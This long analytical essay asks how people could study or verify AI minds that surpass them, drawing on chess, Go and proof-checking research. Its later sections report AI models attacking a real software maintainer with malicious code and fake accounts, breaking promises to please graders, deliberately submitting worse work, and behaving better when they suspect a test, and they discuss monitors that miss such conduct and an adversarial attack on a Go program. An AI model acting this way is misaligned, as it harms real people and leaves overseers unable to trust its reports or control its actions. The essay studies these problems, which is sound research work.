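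The two tests used different models and tasks, so we can't infer that the lack of a score was the only reason for the difference. But they illustrate which answers people can check. Suppose a superintelligence recommends replacing a city's reservoir with a network of wells. Engineers could check its calculations, drill a trial well, and compare its rainfall forecast for next month with what falls. They might even confirm a mathematical result about the network that none of them could have proved, since computers can check proofs written out in enough detail. But they could not check its rainfall forecast for 2080 in time to use it. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether cheaper water was worth losing the lake, because people who agreed about all the consequences could still disagree about that.

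## What people have found out about machines that surpass them

Some machines have been better than every human at one thing for years, though none is yet better than people at virtually everything. Researchers have had time to study these specialized machines, and the results are some evidence of what people could learn about a more general superior mind. Most of it comes from chess and Go, where programs have long beaten every champion, and from mathematics, where AI systems can now solve major open problems.

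### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers still found many human chess concepts in the activity of its neural network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. When the program evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights for these numbers that gives a position a high score if the concept is present. To find one, they took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero had chosen and others it had considered and rejected. They then used a computer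 to search for weights, as many of them zero as possible, that scored the chosen sequence at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

This produced many candidates, but fewer than one in fifty passed both of the researchers' tests. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned the concept could be taught it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They also required the concept to fit positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

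*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, describes an attempt to teach 13 chess concepts to four grandmasters, whom it names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player looked for the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied the continuations that AlphaZero preferred, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the player who started best went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

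In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a white bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could advance and attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained what White gained from the pawn's advance. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and in two of four afterwards.

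Applying an idea to new cases is a large part of understanding it, so the grandmasters' success is evidence against the view that people could never understand a stronger mind's ideas. The result is more striking because they seem to have learned something that nobody could fully describe. Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes in that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than the paper reports.

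Schut and colleagues chose concepts that a weaker program could learn, so we can't infer that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. This filtering matters more for a superintelligence. Some of the chosen concepts were hard even for grandmasters. One involved giving up material for space, and a player who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards, because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

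### Go after move 37

According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous 37th move. The following year a stronger version beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke concluded "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat him did not play perfectly either, since its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat it 89–11 a few months later. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. Taken literally, these ratings mean that a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

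*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

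The professionals might have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so the players had little to recall.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside it did. The review also mentions research in which the quality of professionals' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Players therefore learned from the programs but remained far behind them.

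One problem with this research is that a program, KataGo, marks the players' moves, so a player who copied its mistakes would appear to improve. This is probably not serious in ordinary positions, which KataGo judges much better than people do, but it judges some positions much worse.

### Beating a superhuman program

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it won 97 per cent of its games against a strong version of KataGo. One of the researchers learned to use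 the trick without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

It is easy to teach a novice how to defend against this, so one might expect a superhuman program to manage it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues gave the attacker some more training, using 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, its win rate went from 0 to 92 per cent.
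- Tseng and colleagues had an attacker and a defender train against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one beat it 81 per cent of the time, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power.
- They built a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. It fell for the same trick.

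The defences helped somewhat. For example, the attacker that won 81 per cent of the time did worse when the defender searched further ahead. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human who understood the original would have found them no harder to stop.

Judging by its rating, KataGo should have beaten an opponent this weak almost every time. That prediction was based on games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and it failed against one that was looking for a flaw. By then, professionals had been training with superhuman programs for about five years, apparently without realising how large the flaw was.

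This is also a clear case of weaker investigators discovering something important about a stronger system by experiment. However, they had the big advantage of being able to query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the copy never learned from its defeats.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect this. They object to the idea that every mind can be ranked on a single scale from stupid to superintelligent. In their view, intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals, and there is no neutral way to weigh the huge number of possible goals and environments against each other. If intelligence were judged by the ability to navigate by echoes, for example, humans would rank far below dolphins. They call an intelligence "strange" if its pattern of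 strengths and weaknesses is unlike the usual human one.

Some researchers conclude that an absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, does not show that a system is unintelligent in general, just as optical illusions do not show that people are. They also conclude that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system is good at others. A person who can prove hard theorems can nearly always count the chairs in a photograph, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

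Both conclusions seem right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI systems for as long as the two work differently, but this is less convincing. A machine could have very uneven abilities that all exceed ours, just as a decathlete may be much worse at throwing than at running and still throw further than anyone in the local club.

Repeating a test can help show whether a system's mistakes are random slips or fixed blind spots. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes are random, it will get only about 86 per cent of the questions right five times in a row. If it always fails on the same 3 per cent, it will still get 97 per cent right all five times, and people can look for what the failed questions have in common.

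### A 166-page proof

Mathematics is a less artificial subject than Go, and AI systems have recently become extremely good at it. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that in September 2026 thousands of AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. OpenAI's paper on it is 166 pages long, but Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026) notes that it contains little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide.

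People traditionally check such a paper by reading it. But a sign error in a long calculation can be very hard to spot, and when every page looks competent, the reader has few clues about where to look.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A fairly small program, called the kernel, accepts a step in a proof only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts the whole proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is, and even if no human has read it or its author was trying to cheat. Lean is thus a practical example of a weak checker that can verify the work of a much stronger prover.

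Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes (no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a third cube) and forgets the word "positive". The statement is now false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are none. Lean would accept the proof, and a hurried reader might think it had established something.

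*Automation Without Understanding* describes an example of such problems from geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture using advanced number theory that nobody had expected to be relevant. One team then used an automated system to translate the proof into Lean. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that had the right form but proved nothing, and Lean accepted them. Another team completed a translation but assumed the two deepest results without proof, so its theorem shows only that Erdős was wrong if those results are true.

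The second team's approach is respectable as long as readers notice the assumptions. Mathematicians have good independent reasons to believe the two results. The first team's experience is more worrying, because a superintelligence that wanted to mislead people could hide an empty definition on purpose.

A checked proof leaves people much less to do. They need to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions, but not every step. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that is a few lines, while the proof is enormous. The task would be harder for a claim about fluids, and far harder for "this machine will never harm anyone", where most of the difficulty would be in writing down what we meant.

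### Is a true answer enough?

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao posted it on his blog. The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the goal of understanding. A solution used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that if companies mass-produce answers, nobody will do this work and the ideas will never become part of mathematics. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared getting answers this way to being dropped on the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it.

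In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of how much someone can learn from trying to solve a problem, even without succeeding. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He began with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He found by experiment that, for any power n, if you keep taking differences you end up with n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) repeated for ever. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but trying to prove it led him to a discovery he would not have made by reading that somebody else had proved it.

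Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two different objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what gives mathematics its value, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. He points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood. He also compares old mathematical skills to finding longitude at sea, a skill few people miss now that they have GPS. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but observes that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for their output of papers. He finds it odd to blame machines for being very good at what universities chose to reward.

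Nguyen's comparison works well for people who only want to use a theorem. An engineer can rely on a checked proof without understanding it, much as a sailor can rely on GPS without knowing relativity. The comparison works less well for anyone trying to find out what a superior mind is thinking, since a list of its correct answers would not show that.

In their declaration, the medallists complain that people are not getting the time or the explanations they need to understand the proofs. They do not claim that people would fail to understand the proofs if they had both, or that such a mind would be incomprehensible. The Erdős problem suggests that people often could understand. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, nine mathematicians, including Gowers, published a paper that checked the model's argument and put it into a form other mathematicians could use. If AI systems solved 400 such problems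 in a month and each solution needed nine people, the job would take 3,600 mathematicians. That is not an absurd number, since more than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days. But few of them would be experts on any particular problem, and they would have to finish before the next month's solutions arrived.

### From one subject to all of them

These cases show that people can learn something about a mind much better than theirs at what it does. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, and Go players improved in ways that memorisation does not explain. The cases also fit Egan's suggestion that patient people could follow a superior mind's explanations, although nobody has tried this with a mind superior in every respect.

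Studies of machines that surpass people at games or mathematics are weaker evidence that people could study a general superintelligence, partly because researchers picked subjects that are easy to study. In chess and Go, everyone agrees on who won, and a game ends within hours. In mathematics, a computer can check many of the results. Nobody has a comparable test for running a country or choosing a research programme, so even if a machine were better than people at these, we would have trouble establishing it.

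The Go research may carry over to a superintelligence better than the rest. KataGo's flaw was in Go itself, where its average play was far above any human's, and Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been one of the easiest places to remove such flaws. This suggests that a system could exceed us in every domain and still have weaknesses in each that we could find. A superintelligence might search for its own flaws and repair them, which KataGo could not do. However, nine rounds of automatic attack and repair failed to make a Go program safe from the next attacker, so we should not assume this would be easy.

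The differences in the machines' goals, if they can be said to have goals, are probably more important. KataGo's developers built it to win at Go, so the researchers knew its goal and could tell when they had stopped it from winning. If an experiment failed, they only lost a game. People might be unsure of a superintelligence's goals and unable to risk many failures. AlphaZero and KataGo also couldn't detect that anyone was studying them, and would have had no reason to play differently if they could.

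## Testing AI systems that may know they are being tested

Unlike AlphaZero and KataGo, recent language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. But researchers have advantages in studying them that they would not have with one of Clarke's alien visitors or a god. If an alien regrew a patient's leg and then went home, doctors could not repeat the visit with one detail changed to see whether the alien did the same thing. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, so its developers can copy it, run it again from the same point, change what it has read or learned, compare it with earlier versions, and examine its internal activity while it runs.

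### Can a model recognise a test?

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how well the models could tell the two kinds apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation picked at random, it would have an 83 per cent chance of rating the test as more likely to be a test. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

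Evaluation awareness makes good results harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is reassuring if the models believed the work was real. But, as with the 300 clean tests discussed earlier, a model that recognised every test could have produced the same results.

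A model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks the people in a hacking exercise are simulated, it may attack them even though it would leave real people alone, and so look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks the exercise is a check on its conduct, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied both suspicions because one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.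 In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

A single incident might be a fluke. Unlike a historical event, though, this one could be replayed, and Anthropic repeatedly returned Mythos 5 to a point before the attack and let it continue. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it attacked in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent.

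The attack might also have been an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the model's summary of its own work. During long tasks, models periodically write such a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulated internet in place of the real one, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

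After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its target was simulated, it should have attacked less as evidence that the target was real increased, so an honest mistake seems unlikely.

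Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, interviewing a model can evidently give a different impression from watching it work.

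Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments in its explanations. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The file was not evidence either way, because a human programmer who used such an assistant would have it too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of bad argument, and every one that they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, although they admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

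### Better models, or models that know more?

The same investigation included 100 new simulated scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a tempting target outside its limits. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

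Anthropic's models therefore seem to have improved greatly after Mythos 5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

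Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would attack in 60 per cent of the scenarios it took for real, like its predecessor, and never in those it recognised as tests of its conduct. If it recognised 90 per cent of the scenarios, it would have attacked in 6 per cent of all runs, 20 times the 0.3 per cent that the researchers measured. It would have had to recognise 99.5 per cent of them to bring the rate down to 0.3 per cent. Awareness alone can explain the result only if the model recognised almost every test, so training probably explains part of the drop.

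The measured rate could still be far too low. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, all its attacks came from the other 10 per cent. Its attack rate in situations it took for real would then be 3 per cent, ten times the published figure. That difference would matter to a company that gave the model thousands of difficult tasks.

The two models that scored zero also differed in their reasoning when they stopped short of an attack. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's was mainly about practical obstacles, so that model might behave worse where attacking was easier. Researchers know this only from the models' written reasoning, which they had no independent way to verify.

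GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. It might attack less often if it thought it was on the real internet. However, a model can also be wrong in believing that its surroundings are simulated. In a separate review, Anthropic described four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, especially since the attacks in their scenarios broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed.

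Developers can also search the records of what their models have done. After those four incidents, Anthropic scanned a large body of stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. However, the reviewer may accept a bad excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

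### Comparing stages of one training run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so good behaviour is no evidence of which kind a model is (the likelihood ratio is 1).

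In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two hypotheses by changing what models believed. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

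The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version, but only by about two for the early version. The model seems to have become much more sensitive during training to what it had learned about the grader.

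The researchers used training to give the models beliefs about what the grader wanted. If they had simply told a capable model, it might have recognised this as a test and acted on what it thought the testers hoped to see. They also had to contrast the grader's preferences with another party's, because in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preferences, models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing.

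Two checks make the main result more credible. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also tested the o3 versions on style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training while preferences between the other parties changed relatively little, so the later versions had not just become more suggestible in general.

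These results come mostly from one training run and from programming, and they do not show that OpenAI's released version of o3, which had safety training, would behave this way. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents in the early version made broken promises much less common, probably because both contained so much about honesty. Even with this method, some models still recognised the set-up as a test and favoured users for that reason.

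Even so, researchers can get evidence about how an AI system acquired a tendency, which they could not do with a visiting alien. They can go back to a version that lacked the tendency, find roughly when it appeared, and ask what the training was rewarding at the time. We would meet the alien only as an adult and would have to guess how it came to want what it wants.

### Looking inside

Like AlphaZero's network, a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, in each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the model's output. In one of the simplest methods, a researcher records the activations while a model processes many different passages about cats, averages them, and looks for the same pattern elsewhere. If the pattern appears while the model is writing about furniture, the model may be representing a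 cat on the sofa.

Researchers once hoped to explain whole models in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says they first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but did not find them. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons in very small models. But by 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

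*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary language was proving tractable.

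*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to put a model's activations into words. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards both for making the final list match the original. Leaving out something important usually makes the match worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

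Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method on the model and found cases where it seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Højmark and colleagues mention that a monitor of Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. Researchers can therefore detect some evaluation awareness that they would miss by reading only what a model writes.

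Researchers can also interfere with a model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. The result is hard to interpret, though, because changing a model's activity may disrupt more than its belief that it is being tested.

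The main problem with the translations is that training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, "umbrella" means "gun". The activations would then be reconstructed correctly, but the description would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

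Lindsey says the work is urgent because models' written reasoning may be becoming less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A study like the replay of the July attack, which relied heavily on written reasoning, might be much less informative with a future model.

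Examining a model's internals can also correct a conclusion drawn from ordinary tests. Some developers try to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then check the result by asking the models questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tried seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the models' answers alone would have suggested it was gone.

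### Is a neuron's job enough?

Some researchers are more optimistic about a complete account. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that earlier researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. One neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words when decoded, and to some Bengali that contained them when translated, so inputs that looked like a random mixture were in fact related. In a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately), about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

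*I Can See Everything*, a long review of the reactions, concludes that this is important work but does not show that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Some people at OpenAI welcomed the work as a historic breakthrough, but the review's judgement seems better. An investigator who knew the job of every employee in a large company would know which departments to watch, but not whether the company was planning a takeover. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

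### How capable is it?

To judge whether a model could deceive its testers or escape their control, people need to know how capable it is. The research organisation METR estimates this using a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

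The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and finding the limit of a model's ability requires tasks that it fails. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. It also reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

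If that pace continued for two years, 27 hours would become about 2,700, which is well over a year of full-time work. To time a task that long before using it, METR would have to find skilled people willing to spend more than a year on it, and the models would have improved again by the time those people finished.

METR could use indirect estimates instead, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, raises the further objections that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people doing them. METR acknowledged that a computer could score all the original tasks, that none involved other agents, and that few penalised mistakes. A model might therefore do very well on these tasks and still be poor at work where nobody agrees on what counts as success, such as judging the research proposals in *TASTE*.

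A time horizon also measures what a model did, which may be less than it could do. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude model that deliberately submitted a worse answer because a perfect one might have looked suspicious. A low score is therefore not conclusive evidence of low ability, although a high score still shows that the model has the ability, provided it did not cheat.

Testers may also have less time for each model. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a different METR investigation, in which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez points out that if AI systems help to build their successors, each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on the next. Anthropic also redacted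 most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders cannot assess it, for reasons unrelated to the models' intelligence.

### Do findings about today's models apply to far stronger ones?

All these methods work to some extent on models that fall short of superintelligence. People disagree about how much the methods would reveal about a superintelligence.

The best reason for optimism is that a superintelligence would probably come at the end of a long series of models, each fairly similar to the one before, unlike Shermer's alien, which is a million years ahead of us and has no known history. Researchers could use the earlier models to make a prediction about the next, check it, and correct their theory before the following one. Some of the causes they have found should also apply to stronger systems. For instance, Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what a grader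 rewards is a good strategy in many tasks, so more training should make a model more likely to discover it.

Stronger models may even be easier to study in some ways. Cammarata thinks that neurons in larger networks have narrower functions, which makes them easier to identify, and that each explanation helps with the others, as in a crossword. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares today's models to early steam engines, which people built and used long before they understood them. Studying those engines led to thermodynamics, which applies to engines of any size. A theory of neural networks might similarly apply to networks much more powerful than today's.

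Unlike an AI system, a steam engine doesn't change its behaviour when an engineer attaches a pressure gauge. More capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests, so the tests may become less reliable as models improve. Suppose that over five generations of models, attacks in tests become steadily rarer while evaluation awareness steadily increases. We would expect this if the models were becoming safer, but also if they were only becoming better at recognising tests. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about what a sixth model would do when it was sure that nobody was watching. The extreme case is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against humans once it is strong enough to succeed.

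The record so far is too uneven for confident extrapolation anyway. In the 100 scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent over three successive OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for the more capable Mythos 5. It then fell to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, whereas extrapolating from the first two figures would have predicted a further rise.

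Yampolskiy and Spellchecker were pessimistic about testing a finished superintelligence, but they were willing to extrapolate from a list of failures going back to 1959. They drew the general rule that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it, and they predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI systems became more capable. They also thought that engineers could still test the separate parts of an intelligent agent much as they test ordinary software. Their rule is a little too easy to satisfy, since almost anything fails eventually, but it fits the evidence that failures in one model are a better guide to its successors than passed tests are. If a certain kind of training has made one model seek its grader's approval, developers have reason to look for the same problem in its successors, whereas they have much less reason to assume that the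 successors of a model that passed every test will behave well outside tests.

A theory that will very probably hold for the next model could still fail somewhere in the next ten, because the small risk of failure at each step adds up. Checking the theory on each new model would help, as long as the checks still worked. If a model became able to recognise every test, its results would look better, and researchers might take this as confirmation of their theory. A monitor of the model's internal activity might warn them, but only if it still worked on the new model.
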